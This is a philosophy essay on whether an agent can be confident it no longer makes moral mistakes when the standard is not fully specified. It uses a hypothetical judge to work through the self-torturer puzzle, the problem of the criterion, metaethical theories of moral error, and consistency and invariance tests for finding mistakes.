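# Whether an agent can be confident that it no longer makes normative mistakes when the standard is not fully specified

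## The question and what it takes to state it

Moral epistemology studies how people can know, or reasonably believe, that something is right or wrong. Much of it deals with single beliefs, such as the belief that slavery is wrong. A related question concerns a whole record of conduct. Suppose someone wants to act as she ought to, and has found and corrected past mistakes. Could she ever be confident that none remain? An engineer who checks a bridge against a written specification can at least say what passing the check would mean. This agent has no written specification. The standard for her actions is whatever settles which actions, or sequences of actions, are right, and she cannot fully describe it.

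A hypothetical judge sentences several hundred offenders over thirty years. She wants each offender to get the sentence they deserve. She can name some factors that matter, such as the harm done and the offender's intent, but she has no formula for weighing them and suspects her list is incomplete. Late in her career, she rereads her early files and now thinks some of the sentences she imposed were wrong. She changes her practice and wonders whether anything is still wrong with it.

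### Factual, instrumental and normative mistakes

The judge makes a factual mistake if she sentences a man to four years for planning a robbery that his brother planned. She makes an instrumental mistake if she wants an offender to keep his job and knows his shift times, but orders him to report to the police every weekday morning when he should be at work. Her facts and her aim are fine, but the order defeats the aim.

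Now suppose that she adds a year to a burglar's sentence because the house belonged to a well-known family. She knows what he took and from whom, and her order has the effect she wants. If a victim's prominence doesn't affect what an offender deserves, she has still wronged him. This is a normative mistake, which means doing or valuing what one shouldn't, even with the facts right and the means well chosen.

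More information does not always remove mistakes of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* observes that two people can agree that capital punishment has no general deterrent value and still disagree about whether it is ever justified, because one of them thinks it "fits" certain crimes. It also warns that many disputes that look moral depend on religion, economics or psychology, or on a disputant's personal stake. So the judge cannot assume that every sentence she regrets was a normative mistake. She has to hold the facts fixed and ask whether the sentence still looks wrong.

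The mere possibility of normative mistakes is not a defect in the judge's standard. In *The Error Condition*, Fix starts from the idea that normative principles can exist only where error is possible. The judge hopes to be someone who could go wrong but does not. Theories differ on what would make a sentence wrong when nobody can state the standard.

### Why a series is harder to judge than an act

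A record can be faulty even if nobody would object to any single entry. Suppose the judge gives her first burglar twelve months, and gives each later burglar one week more than the last for much the same crime. Nobody who read two neighbouring files would object to the extra week. But the fifty-third burglar gets two years. If the same crime deserves the same punishment, at least one of the first and fifty-third burglars did not get what he deserved, and comparing their sentences does not show which. Checking for such faults also takes far more work than reading files one by one. Three hundred sentences make 44,850 pairs, not counting longer runs.

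Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) gave the general problem a form that philosophers still debate. A man wears a device that passes electric current through his body. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account (*Dynamic Choice*, 2007), the device has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring ones. Once a week he may compare all the settings, after which he goes back to the one he was at and chooses whether to stay there or move up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, and he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

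At every setting he can get another $10,000 for a change he cannot feel, so he prefers stopping at 1 to stopping at 0, stopping at 2 to stopping at 1, and so on up the dial. If he acts on these preferences every week, then after about nineteen years he has $10 million and is in excruciating pain, and he would gladly give back the money to return to 0. His preferences therefore form a loop. If they were transitive (so that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z), his thousand preferences for each setting over the one before would imply that he prefers 1,000 to 0, but he prefers 0 to 1,000.

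The self-torturer has tried the settings and knows what each one pays, so ignorance does not explain what went wrong. He also cannot find the step at which he should have stopped. Quinn adds, in a passage quoted in Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, that no experiment could identify a first setting that the man likes less than setting 0, or even a first setting at which his preferences become indeterminate.

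Quinn meant this as a puzzle about serving one's own preferences, but the pattern also appears elsewhere. White (2015) says in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that it is common for repeated acts to do significant cumulative harm even when the harm of any one act is insubstantial. Moral preferences can form the same loop. Portmore's example is an official who would rather not order one more citizen to cut their carbon emissions, however many she has already ordered, but who still prefers ordering all of them to ordering none.

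One reply is that the steps only look harmless. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, discuss a version by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, in which the man tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each one. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one up 4% of the time. Since he describes the top and bottom of the dial differently, such frequencies must change somewhere in between, and he should treat the change as evidence of extra pain. *The Self-Torturer*, a chapter of *Paradox Lost*, likewise concludes that pain can grow by amounts too small to notice, and that an unnoticed harm can outweigh a noticed benefit.

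Tenenbaum and Raffman are not persuaded, because the man may care only about how he feels now, and how often he would use a word on other occasions is not a feeling. They also describe a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Every choice she faces is identical, so better evidence could not reveal a tipping point. Their solution appeals to "vague projects", which are not completed at any definite moment. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, objects that the puzzle may just be the paradox of the heap, in which taking away one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

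Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, gets further than these replies because he needs no view about vagueness or about how well people report their pain. He also makes the case plainly moral: a thousand people each decide whether to raise the power of a machine by one level, and someone else feels the result. The argument in their defence is that no single level is worse for the victim than the level below it, and that an act which is guaranteed to leave the victim no worse off is permissible. Elga tests the two claims together with a pair of lotteries:

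- The first lottery gives the victim an equal chance of each level from 0 to 999.
- The second gives an equal chance of each level from 1 to 1,000.

We can match the tickets in order, 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and so on. If no level is worse than the one below it, then whichever ticket comes up, the second lottery leaves the victim no worse off than the first. Choosing the second should therefore be permissible and do the victim no harm. But the two lotteries share every level from 1 to 999. The second only replaces a one-in-a-thousand chance of no discomfort with an equal chance of horrible discomfort, which is clearly worse for the victim. So the two claims cannot both be true. Anyone who keeps the rule about permissible acts must accept that the steps are not all harmless, and Elga notes that on some views of vagueness this can hold even though no statement naming a harmful step is true.

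Someone auditing her own conduct can therefore have good reason to believe that a series of acts contains a mistake without being able to say which act it was. If she checks the acts one at a time and finds nothing wrong, she has learned rather little about the series. Quinn advised the self-torturer to pick a reasonable stopping point and keep to it, which amounts to assessing a plan instead of separate steps. The judge could similarly set a prison term for burglary and depart from it only for a reason she can name.

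### Unknown, partly recognisable, or indeterminate

"Underspecified" covers several situations, and the hope of being free of mistakes looks different in each.

There may be an exact answer that the judge has not found. Perhaps what an offender deserves depends on harm and intent in fixed proportions, and she has the proportions wrong. Each of her sentences is then right or wrong whatever she thinks of it. Because she does not know the standard, her record could be full of mistakes, or free of them, without her realizing it.

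Or she may be able to recognise the standard in some cases and not in others, which is probably the usual situation. She is sure that ten years is too much for a stolen bicycle, but she cannot say whether fourteen months or eighteen is right for a particular assault. *The Action-Guidingness of Rational Principles*, an article on long-term and indeterminate ends, explains that people usually think someone who fails a normative standard is in some way at fault because such standards are supposed to be ones that she can recognise and be guided by, at least in normally favourable circumstances. On that view, it would be strange to hold the judge to a standard that no one could recognise at all.

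The standard may also be indeterminate, so that for some choices there is nothing further to know. The *Dynamic Choice* entry gives the example of Kay, for whom a six-day beach holiday with her children is neither better nor worse than a two-month painting course. If the two were equally good, adding a seventh day at the beach would make the holiday better than the course. It does not, so they are not equally good either. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. A short prison term and a long spell of unpaid work might be incommensurable as punishments for the same offence. Philosophers dispute whether any options really are incommensurable, but they widely agree that people often treat some options as if they were.

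An agent's choices can still go wrong when the standard is indeterminate. The same entry describes John Broome's example of Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. If obeying God and saving Isaac are incommensurable, Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain, and may just as reasonably turn back at the foot of it. But turning back there is definitely worse than never setting out, because he has already damaged his son's trust in him. Two defensible choices have led to a worse outcome than another he could have had.

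If the judge's standard is unknown, the claim that she makes no mistakes is true or false, but she cannot tell which. If the standard is indeterminate, the claim may be neither true nor false for some of the sentences she imposes, though ten years for stealing a bicycle is still clearly a mistake. She would find it hard to tell these cases apart, because in all of them she thinks for a long time about the sentence for an assault and reaches no answer.

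### Four claims that "confident" can cover

When the judge says that she is confident, she might mean any of these:

1. This act is right.
2. None of my acts is wrong.
3. No later inquiry will show an error.
4. I know that I know this.

Confidence that one act is right is modest. It needs a clear case and nothing more, and the judge has clear cases.

It is hard to be confident that none of many acts is wrong, if only because small chances of error add up. Suppose a judge is 99% sure that each of three hundred sentences she has passed is right, and that the chances are independent. The probability that all of them are right is 0.99^300, or about 5%. To be 95% sure of the whole record, she would need to be about 99.98% sure of each sentence. A judge's errors are not really independent, because one wrong view about remorse would distort every sentence in which remorse played a part. Such links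 raise the probability of an error-free record above 5%, and to 99% if the sentences are either all right or all wrong. But they also mean that any errors are likely to affect many sentences at once. The calculation leaves out faults that belong to the series as a whole.

The claim about later inquiry is in one respect weaker than the claim that no sentence is wrong. If no sentence is wrong, nobody can show that one is, but a wrong sentence may also stay hidden because no one looks or no one ever has the means to see it. The claim about later inquiry could therefore come true merely because the files burned. It is still an ambitious prediction about what better-informed people will find, since it concerns methods and arguments that the judge has not met. Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, quotes the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid to show that people can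 recognise an error when they arrive at it. Reid describes a traveller of good judgment who takes a wrong track and suspects nothing while the road is fair, until it ends in a coal pit. An undeserved sentence, however, may never lead to anything as unmistakable as the pit.

Knowing that one knows is the most demanding claim, whichever of the others it is attached to. The judge must be right, have good grounds, and have established that her grounds are good. Chisholm, following Spinoza, holds that a person can know something without knowing that she knows it. If they are correct, the judge can know that a ten-year sentence for stealing a bicycle is undeserved even if she can't establish that she knows it, and this inability is no reason to give up the judgement.

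The question of whether an agent can be confident that it no longer makes normative mistakes is mostly about the second claim, restricted to present and future acts. People who argue about it often switch to the other claims. For example, a sceptic who points out that nobody can certify her own judgement attacks only the fourth claim, and someone who replies that some acts are obviously right defends only the first.

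### The problem of the criterion

An older problem is how the judge could begin to check at all. Chisholm explains it with an example from Descartes. Someone sorting a pile of apples can throw out the bad ones because they look, feel and taste different from good ones. Someone who wants to throw out bad beliefs needs a method for recognising them. To know that the method is good, she has to know that it sorts beliefs correctly, and she cannot know that unless she can already tell good beliefs from bad. Chisholm asks what we know and how we are to decide whether we know it. We seem to need an answer to each question before we can answer the other.

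DePaul (1988), in *The Problem of the Criterion and Coherence Methods in Ethics*, applies the problem to ethics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, his two questions are which of our actions are morally right and what the criteria of right action are. The judge faces both questions in her files. She seems to need the standard to pick out the undeserved sentences. But she also seems to need some sentences she knows are deserved, so that she can see what they have in common and work out the standard.

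Chisholm recognises three responses. The sceptic concludes that no one can answer either question. The "methodist" starts from a criterion and applies it to the cases, like a judge who decides that punishment must be proportional to harm and then sentences everyone by that rule. The "particularist" starts from cases she is sure of and builds the criterion to fit them. Chisholm sides with the particularist. He objects that a methodist's criterion is sweeping and arbitrary, and that the empiricist version rejects good beliefs along with bad ones. A judge who looks only at harm would have to punish a careless driver and a poisoner alike if each had killed one person, and most people would take that as a reason to drop the criterion.

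Chisholm does not claim to have proved his side. He says that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question", that is, by assuming something that the other parties deny. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and calls the particularist's starting cases an unfounded assumption. That objection is stronger in the judge's case, because she has no history of being wrong about things like Chisholm's example of obvious knowledge, that this is a hand, but she has been wrong about sentences, including some that she once felt sure of. DePaul prefers a method that revises cases and principles in the light of each other and treats neither as final, though he concedes that this does not escape Chisholm's point about begging the question.

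Scepticism would also undermine the judge's reason for asking whether mistakes remain, which is that she has already found some. If nobody can tell a deserved sentence from an undeserved one, then she found no mistakes in her early files and merely changed her mind about them. To ask the question, she has to grant that some of her judgements are good enough to count against others. This requires much less than having the standard, and some tests for mistakes require nothing more. For example, a judge who sees that one burglar got twelve months and another got two years for the same crime can know that one of the terms is wrong before she knows which.

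## What makes an action a mistake when nobody can state the standard

The judge knows that she sentenced at least one of the two burglars wrongly, but she cannot say what makes a sentence wrong. Metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral judgements are and whether anything makes them true, offers several answers. What she can be confident of depends on which answer is correct.

Suppose the judge believes that offenders who show real remorse deserve less punishment, and takes three months off their sentences. A colleague believes that remorse doesn't affect how much punishment they deserve. The two judges agree on all the facts. Metaethical theories differ on what would make the first judge mistaken.

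### Moral realism

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or would think of them. On this view, a moral judgement, like a judgement about the weather, is correct if things are as it represents them. If remorse makes no difference to what people deserve, every one of the judge's three-month reductions was a mistake, and would have been even if all judges did the same and no amount of thought could change their minds.

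Realism therefore leaves room for mistakes that nobody can ever detect. In *Fallibility without Facts*, Gamester (2021) considers the version of realism on which moral facts are unlike any other kind of fact. He points out that nothing obviously guarantees that someone's best efforts would lead her to beliefs that match such facts.

The judge may still rarely be wrong, and she may still know what some people deserve, just as a doctor can know that a patient has measles even though doctors sometimes misdiagnose. But she needs some reason to think her sense of what people deserve responds to what they really deserve. Some realists say we detect moral facts by intuition. Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, compares this to a kind of extra-sensory perception that nobody has properly described, and Gamester is just as dismissive. But both defend a rival theory, and a realist who thinks moral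 facts are ordinary facts about, say, human welfare needs no special faculty to detect them. Even this realist has to admit that everyone might have fixed on the wrong ordinary facts.

### Simple relativism

A simple relativist holds that a moral judgement is true or false only relative to someone's moral outlook. On this account, the judge's view of remorse is true for her and her colleague's is true for him. Lenman objects that this leaves them with no disagreement. Both can accept that the reductions are right relative to her outlook and wrong relative to his, so it is unclear what they were arguing about.

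The view also implies that the judge's outlook cannot be mistaken. She can still get the facts wrong or act against that outlook, for example by denying a remorseful man his three months because she is in a bad mood.

Gamester gives a deliberately silly theory that shows how little this kind of safety is worth. On this theory, a moral judgement is correct if and only if I agree with it. The judge could then call her early sentences mistaken, since she no longer agrees with them, and be certain that all her present moral views are correct. But she would have been just as certain when she added a year to a burglar's sentence because his victims were well known, and she will be again after she next changes her mind.

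### Idealisation and constructivism

Idealising accounts of rightness define the right answer as what an improved version of the agent would endorse. The improvements usually include knowing all the relevant facts, having no inconsistent beliefs and imagining other people's experiences vividly. An improved version of the judge would have read every study of reoffending, noticed every inconsistency in her files, and fully pictured both the prison cell and the burgled house. If this improved judge would not reduce sentences for remorse, then on such an account the actual judge's reductions are mistakes.

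Constructivists hold that a standpoint or procedure produces moral truths rather than discovering them. Many idealise the standpoint, but they disagree about how much two improved people must have in common. If the right answers for each person come from that person's own values, the judge and her colleague could improve as far as possible, still disagree, and both be right. If the right answers come from requirements that any rational agent must accept, then as long as the two disagree, at least one of them has more improving to do. Lenman calls someone an "optimistic rationalist" if they think that the facts and very thin norms of rationality could resolve every moral disagreement. He suggests that some followers of Kant qualify, and assumes that they are wrong.

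On all these versions, whatever the judge's improved self endorses is right by definition, but the actual judge can be mistaken, perhaps often. She cannot consult her improved self, and a little improvement may even take her further from the right answer. Suppose she spends a month listening to victims and becomes convinced that remorse should count for nothing, then spends a month listening to prisoners and changes her mind back. If the reductions for remorse were right all along, her sentencing got worse in between, even though she understood more than before. She can therefore be confident in a judgement only to the extent that she has reason to think further improvement would not change it. Philosophers also dispute whether there is a single improved standpoint for her to aim at.

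### Quasi-realism

Expressivists think that moral judgements express attitudes, such as disapproval, and do not describe the world. A. J. Ayer, an early expressivist, concluded that "stealing is wrong" is neither true nor false. Simon Blackburn agreed that moral judgements express attitudes but wanted to keep ordinary talk of moral truth and error, a project he called quasi-realism.

Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, explains how the quasi-realist project starts. Saying it is true that stealing is wrong is just saying that stealing is wrong, so anyone who can say stealing is wrong can also say it is true. A person making a moral judgment can also say that torture would be wrong whatever people thought of it. She is then expressing a disapproval of torture that extends to imaginary situations in which everyone, including her, likes it.

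This lets her call other people's judgements and her own earlier ones false, but it does not yet explain how she can doubt a judgement she still holds. Someone who says "I think grass is green, but I might be mistaken" means that her belief may not represent the grass accurately. If disapproval of stealing does not represent anything, it is hard to see what she is worried about when she says she might be mistaken about stealing.

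Blackburn answered in *Ruling Passions* (1998). He admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence, and he sees that lacking them leads other people to bad opinions. It would be "unpardonably smug" to think he could not share these defects, so he can suspect that they cause some of his own opinions. On this account, when the judge wonders whether she is wrong about remorse, she is wondering whether she would give up her view if she improved in ways she admires.

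Bex-Priestley pictures this as a hall of possible observers, arranged by how well informed and how sensitive they are. The judge admires Irene, who is much better informed and more sensitive than she is. If Irene admires someone else, the judge should care what that person thinks. The chain may end with Edna, who would not approve of any further change to herself. It may also go on forever, in which case the truth is the verdict that no later observer overturns, if there is one. If the chain forms a circle, the truth is whatever all the observers in it agree on. Bex-Priestley claims only that the best observers believe what is true, not that their agreement makes it true, which distinguishes his view from idealisation.

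### Egan's argument

Andy Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), grants that instability under improvement explains many of our worries about moral error. He argues that it cannot explain the worry about one kind of error. He calls a belief stable if no change that its holder would endorse as an improvement would lead the holder to give it up. A fundamental moral error is a moral belief that is stable and still mistaken. Egan's argument, which Bex-Priestley quotes, involves three claims:

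- **No smugness:** there is no kind of moral error that other people can make but that I can know a priori (that is, without looking at any evidence about myself) that I do not make.
- **Fundamental fallibility:** people's stable moral beliefs can be mistaken.
- **First-person immunity:** I can know a priori that I make no fundamental moral error.

The case for fundamental fallibility rests on imaginary people such as Allan Gibbard's perfectly consistent Caligula, who aims only to make others suffer as much as possible. Nothing he would count as an improvement would change his mind, so his belief that torture is the thing to do is stable, but it is surely mistaken.

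Egan derives first-person immunity from Blackburn's account of doubt. On that account, the judge's belief about remorse is mistaken only if some improving change would lead her to give it up. A stable belief would survive every improving change, so if her belief is stable, it is not mistaken.

Her colleague has no such protection, because she need not share his idea of an improvement. His belief might survive every change he would endorse but not the changes she would endorse. She can therefore think that he is permanently cut off from the truth about remorse, but she cannot think this about herself. This asymmetry breaks Blackburn's own rule against smugness.

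### Real improvements and apparent ones

Blackburn replied in *Truth and A Priori Possibility* (2009) that Egan had conflated two claims. The first is that a belief is true if no improvement would undermine it. The second is that a belief is true if nothing its holder could recognise as an improvement would undermine it. Blackburn accepts the first and rejects the second. The judge may be so set in her ways that nothing she would call an improvement could shake her belief about remorse, although a real improvement would. Her belief would then be stable in Egan's sense but still mistaken.

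The distinction is sound and easy to apply to other people, but a problem arises when the judge applies it to herself. Sebastian Köhler argued in *What Is the Problem with Fundamental Moral Error?* (2015) that Blackburn had not said what state of mind someone expresses with the words "I might be stably mistaken". According to Bex-Priestley, Köhler thinks that no consistent state of mind fits those words. The judge would have to think that her belief will survive every change she considers an improvement. She would also have to approve of becoming like Edna and think that she might give up the belief if she did. But the changes she approves of are the changes she considers improvements, so she would be thinking both that her belief will survive becoming like Edna and that it might not.

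A realist can say without difficulty that a moral belief may be mistaken, because she means that it may not fit the moral facts. A quasi-realist who wants to say the same has to explain what those words express, so Blackburn must do more than point out a flaw in how Egan put his argument.

### What would change her mind, and what could

Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, tries to supply the missing explanation. He begins by noting that Egan's definition of stability is ambiguous when several changes follow one another. It could mean any of these:

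| Reading | The belief is stable if I would not give it up after any series of changes that... |
|---|---|
| Endgame | I would regard as improvements once the series was over |
| From-now | I would regard as improvements by my present standards |
| Each-stage | I would regard as improvements at the time of each change |

Suppose the judge now thinks that the only way to improve her sentencing is to read more law reports, and that no number of them would change her view of remorse. Her belief is stable on the from-now reading. But the reports might convince her that she ought to listen to victims, and the victims might change her mind, so the belief is not stable on the each-stage reading. The endgame reading has a different problem, because it makes the belief unstable if some drug would cause her to drop it and be glad she had, even though she now has no reason to take the drug. Ridge prefers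 the each-stage reading because someone whose belief is stable in this sense has no rational way to abandon it.

He then argues that Egan confuses "would" with "could". If I dropped my pen, it would fall. I can be extremely confident of this and still admit that it might not, because I give a nonzero probability to strange alternatives, such as a fairy holding it up. What would happen depends on situations close to the actual one, whereas what might happen includes everything I have not completely ruled out. Similarly, the judge can believe her view of remorse would survive every improvement and still admit that it might not. She can therefore think that it is stable and that it might be mistaken.

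Egan's problem comes back if an agent is certain that no possible series of improvements could change her mind. Ridge calls a belief that no such improvements could change hyper-stable, and he agrees that nobody can consistently think her own belief is both hyper-stable and possibly mistaken. But he says that being certain a belief is hyper-stable is smug on any theory of moral judgement. He is very confident that pleasure is sometimes good as an end, but some of his intelligent colleagues argue that nothing is good at all, and he doesn't think he can reasonably give their view zero probability. His reply assumes that expressivists can make sense of degrees of confidence in moral claims, which he admits is a substantial assumption.

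Gamester objects that Ridge explains the wrong thought. Ridge shows that the judge can think "my belief is stable, and it could be mistaken". To be on equal terms with her colleague, she has to be able to think "it could be that my belief is both stable and mistaken". I can expect a pen to fall and admit that it could stay in the air, but I cannot think that it could fall and stay in the air at once. On Ridge's account, the judge's belief is not stable in any situation where it is mistaken. Gamester's objection seems right, and if so, the asymmetry that Egan found remains.

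### Accepting the asymmetry

Bex-Priestley also thinks that Ridge's reply fails, but he is content with the result. He argues that an expressivist must accept, of each of her moral judgements, that necessarily, if it is stable, it is true. To deny this, she would have to believe both that the judgement might not survive the changes she approves of and that it must survive all the changes she considers improvements. These are the same changes, so the denial is inconsistent.

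Ridge considers a similar argument about what would be true if one of his judgements became hyper-stable. He answers that he would judge that future self by his present standards and find him dogmatic. This does not answer Bex-Priestley's version, which is about judgements the judge holds now. Some of them may be stable without her knowing it, and the conditional applies even if she is not certain of anything.

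If the quasi-realist is immune to fundamental error, she has to give up one of Egan's other claims. She could say that nobody is ever fundamentally mistaken, either because everyone's inquiry would end in the same place or because Caligula's judgements are true for Caligula. Bex-Priestley is unwilling to say that Caligula speaks the truth, so he gives up the rule against smugness. He thinks this is harmless in practice, because he has never met anyone he believes to be as deeply mistaken as Caligula, and he knows from experience that other people can find moral truth as well as he can. He may also doubt any particular belief of his own, but he cannot coherently believe that his false beliefs are incapable of correction.

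This guarantees the judge only that, if she is wrong about remorse, some series of changes she would welcome would lead her to see it. She cannot infer from this whether she is wrong or whether she will ever go through those changes. Nor can she use it to show that she is right, because she would first have to know that her belief is stable, and she has tried only a few of the possible improvements.

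The guarantee also does not show that her judgement is good. Ridge observes that anyone else who accepts quasi-realism can correctly infer that they have the same immunity. Caligula could read Blackburn and conclude that he is not fundamentally mistaken either. Bex-Priestley would answer that the judge, unlike Caligula, can reach the truth because she has qualities that make her a decent moral inquirer. This may well be true, but the judge relies on her own moral judgement to decide which qualities those are.

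### Smugness between people who have to live together

Lenman treats smugness as a fault of character. People who live together need to talk about their moral disagreements, and someone who never changes his mind is useless in such a conversation, as is someone with no confidence in anything he believes. The virtue lies between the two, and Lenman thinks it requires reciprocity, meaning that I should not ask you to be more open to persuasion than I am prepared to be. A quasi-realist can follow this rule as well as anyone, so at this level there is no asymmetry between the judge and her colleague.

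He also doubts that human disagreements are often fundamental, since even people who disagree bitterly agree about a great deal. As a clear case of fundamental disagreement, he imagines the Others, clever creatures in a remote galaxy whose moral beliefs strike us as alien and rather horrible. He sees no point in saying that they are wrong and we are right, because morality is for working out how to live with the people in our community. Gamester replies that the Others might travel to Earth, and that we would then need something to say about who is right.

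Lenman's rule gives the judge good advice about how to argue with her colleague, but two judges can be equally open to persuasion and equally wrong. Lenman remarks that history is full of people who were unshakeably confident of moral beliefs that he rejects just as confidently. He does not worry that we might be cut off from moral truth, because he does not think moral truth is objective enough for that to be possible. This can reassure the judge only if she accepts his theory.

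### When reasonable people would never agree

Gamester tries to remove the asymmetry without giving up expressivism. He starts with all the ways the judge's moral outlook could keep improving. Her outlook includes views about which outlooks are better than others, and these views may change as she improves. An outlook is accessible to her if she could reach it through a series of changes, each an improvement by the standards of the outlook she has at that point. Her present and accessible outlooks together favour a judgement if, in each of them, she has settled on it for good or could still come to do so.

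In a first version of the theory, a judgement is determinately correct if and only if the judge's accessible outlooks favour it. Suppose one series of improvements would lead her to settle permanently on reductions for remorse, and another would lead her to settle permanently against them. Then neither answer is determinately correct, and Gamester says she might as well toss a coin on this question.

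This version is still smug, because it gives the judge's outlook a special role merely for being hers. So Gamester adds the outlooks accessible from every other starting point that the judge would regard as reasonable after successful inquiry. If her colleague's starting point is one of these, and his improvements could only lead him to reject the reductions, then it is indeterminate whether remorse should shorten a sentence. Neither judge has made the kind of error that the other is immune to. The judge may still treat Caligula differently if she has grounds for thinking his outlook is worse than hers, and Gamester does not consider that smug.

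Someone might object that all these outlooks could favour an answer that is wrong. Gamester calls this the limited fallibility objection and gives two replies. First, the judge can make sense of this possibility by supposing that expressivism is false and, say, some form of realism is true. Second, if expressivism is true, Gamester sees no reason why she should have to allow for the possibility. It would mean that even her best efforts lead her away from the truth, and taking this seriously would undermine ordinary moral inquiry.

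Gamester's theory also increases the number of questions that may have no determinate answer. If reasonable people disagree in this permanent way about the death penalty or eating meat, neither side is determinately right. Gamester doubts that such disagreement is widespread, and suspects, for example, that people who think eating meat is permissible could change their minds with enough information and reflection. In *Expressivism and moral vagueness* (2025), he uses a related idea to explain borderline cases of right and wrong, which he describes as resisting inquiry.

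If Gamester is correct, the judge can go wrong by treating a question as settled when it has no determinate answer. But she is unlikely to notice when she does. After she and her colleague have argued about remorse for ten years without agreeing, they cannot tell whether they ever will.

### Whether a standard can bind someone who cannot violate it

All these theories, apart from simple relativism, allow the judge to be mistaken about what people deserve. Some philosophers think that an agent is subject to a principle only if she can go wrong with respect to it. Douglas Lavin's *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error* (2004) calls this the error constraint. Christine Korsgaard had relied on it in discussing the principle that we should take the means to our ends. She argued that if whatever a person does shows what her ends are, she can never fail to pursue them, and the principle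 gives her no guidance. Lavin thinks that philosophers have been too quick to accept the constraint.

Kant's account of the holy will is an argument against the view that a standard applies only to agents that can violate it. A holy will is perfectly good and follows the moral law by its nature. It would be odd to tell a being with such a will that it ought to follow the law, because it could not do anything else, but Kant held that the law still applies to it.

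The dispute bears on what the judge should hope for. Suppose that every sentence she passes from now on will be right. She would still be able to pass a wrong one, just as someone who always tells the truth is able to lie, so she remains subject to the standard whether or not Lavin's doubts about the error constraint are justified. Someone whose character made a wrong sentence impossible would be more like Kant's holy will and, if the constraint is true, would not really be subject to the standard.

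Simple relativism differs from both cases. It makes the judge's moral outlook safe from error, whatever her character, because nothing in that outlook counts as an error. The silly theory that a judgement is correct if and only if I agree with it would protect a careless judge as completely as a careful one. Even someone who sides with Kant can see that such safety is no achievement, since the holy will follows a law that is not made true by the will's agreement.

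### No guarantee for the judge as she is

None of these theories guarantees that the actual, unimproved judge's sentences are free of mistakes, unless it leaves her nothing to be wrong about. If realism is true, her beliefs may fail to match the moral facts. If the right answer is what her improved self would endorse, she may judge very differently from that self. On Blackburn's and Gamester's views, she may hold beliefs that she would give up if she improved. Quasi-realists can at most assure her that she could correct her mistakes in ways she would welcome.

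The judge also does not know which theory is true. Gamester's reply to the limited fallibility objection implies that if she thinks realism has even a small chance of being true, she should allow some chance that she makes mistakes no improvement would reveal, however persuasive she finds quasi-realism.

A judge can look for particular mistakes without deciding between the theories. Suppose she gives different sentences to two burglars who deserved the same punishment. A realist will say that at least one sentence does not fit the facts. Someone who appeals to an improved version of the judge will say that this version would not have passed both sentences, and a quasi-realist who admires coherence will expect one of them to be revised. Even a simple relativist will find a mistake if the judge's own outlook requires her to treat like cases alike.

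## Finding a mistake without knowing the right answer

The judge can use the rule that like cases deserve like sentences to find mistakes, even though it is only a small part of her standard and doesn't determine whether a burglar deserves six months or six years. Several other tests can also reveal mistakes using only part of the standard.

### Comparing like cases

To run a consistency test, the judge needs a set of her judgements and a view about which cases are alike in all relevant ways. The test identifies pairs of judgements that cannot both be right.

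Suppose she picks 120 burglary sentences from her files and sorts them into 60 pairs, so that the two burglars in each pair did about the same harm with about the same intent. In 42 pairs, both burglars got the same term. In the other 18, one got at least three months more than the other. If the burglars in each pair deserved the same term, at least one sentence in each of those 18 pairs is wrong, which makes at least 18 of the 120 sentences, or 15%, wrong.

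The true figure could be much higher. Both sentences in a mismatched pair may be wrong, and so may both sentences in a matching pair, since she could have given two men twelve months each when each deserved six. She can conclude only that between 18 and 120 of the sentences are wrong.

The result also depends on how well she matched the cases. If remorse affects what people deserve and she ignored it when she paired the cases, some of the 18 differences may be justified. If she instead treated every small difference between two burglaries as important, no two cases would be alike and she would find no mistakes. If her standard is indeterminate, so that any term from twelve to eighteen months is acceptable for a certain kind of burglary, two men could get different terms without either sentence being a mistake.

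### Changing only what should not matter

The judge can avoid the matching problem by taking a single case and changing one feature that she is sure is irrelevant. If her judgement changes, something is wrong with it. This is an invariance test, and psychologists use the same method to find out whether people's choices depend on the wording of the options.

Katia Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, describes studies in which people compared job applicants whose CVs were identical except for the names. People were much more likely to favour applicants with stereotypically white names over those with stereotypically black names. Anyone who thinks that a name is not a qualification can see that these preferences are mistaken, without knowing how good any of the applicants would be at the job.

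The judge could test herself in the same way. Suppose a clerk summarises forty burglaries and writes two versions of each summary, which differ only in whether the victims are well known. The judge sentences all eighty burglars in random order, over a long enough period that she doesn't recognise the pairs. These are her (invented) results:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Average term when the victims are well known | 16 months |
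| Average term when they are not | 13 months |
| Pairs with a longer term when the victims are well known | 25 |
| Pairs with a shorter term when the victims are well known | 5 |
| Pairs with the same term | 10 |

Some of these differences could be random, because a judge who sees the same file twice may give different sentences. But random variation should go in both directions equally often. If all the differences were random, a split of 25 to 5 or worse against the burglars of well-known people would come up about once in 6,000 tries. The judge therefore has strong evidence that a victim's fame affects her sentences, even if she was unaware of it.

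She still has to be right that fame is irrelevant. If burglaries of well-known people do more harm, for instance because reporters then crowd around the house, some of the extra three months may be deserved. She also has to think of a feature before she can vary it. A judge who never wonders whether an offender's accent affects her will not ask her clerk to change it, and the accent will remain a blind spot, a source of mistakes that her present methods cannot detect. Finally, the comparison cannot reveal an error that affects both versions of a case equally, such as sending burglars to prison if no burglar should go there at all.

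### Preferences that go round in a circle

The self-torturer's preferences formed a loop. Philosophers and economists often use a money pump to show what is wrong with this. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the person wants to make, that leaves her back where she started but with less money.

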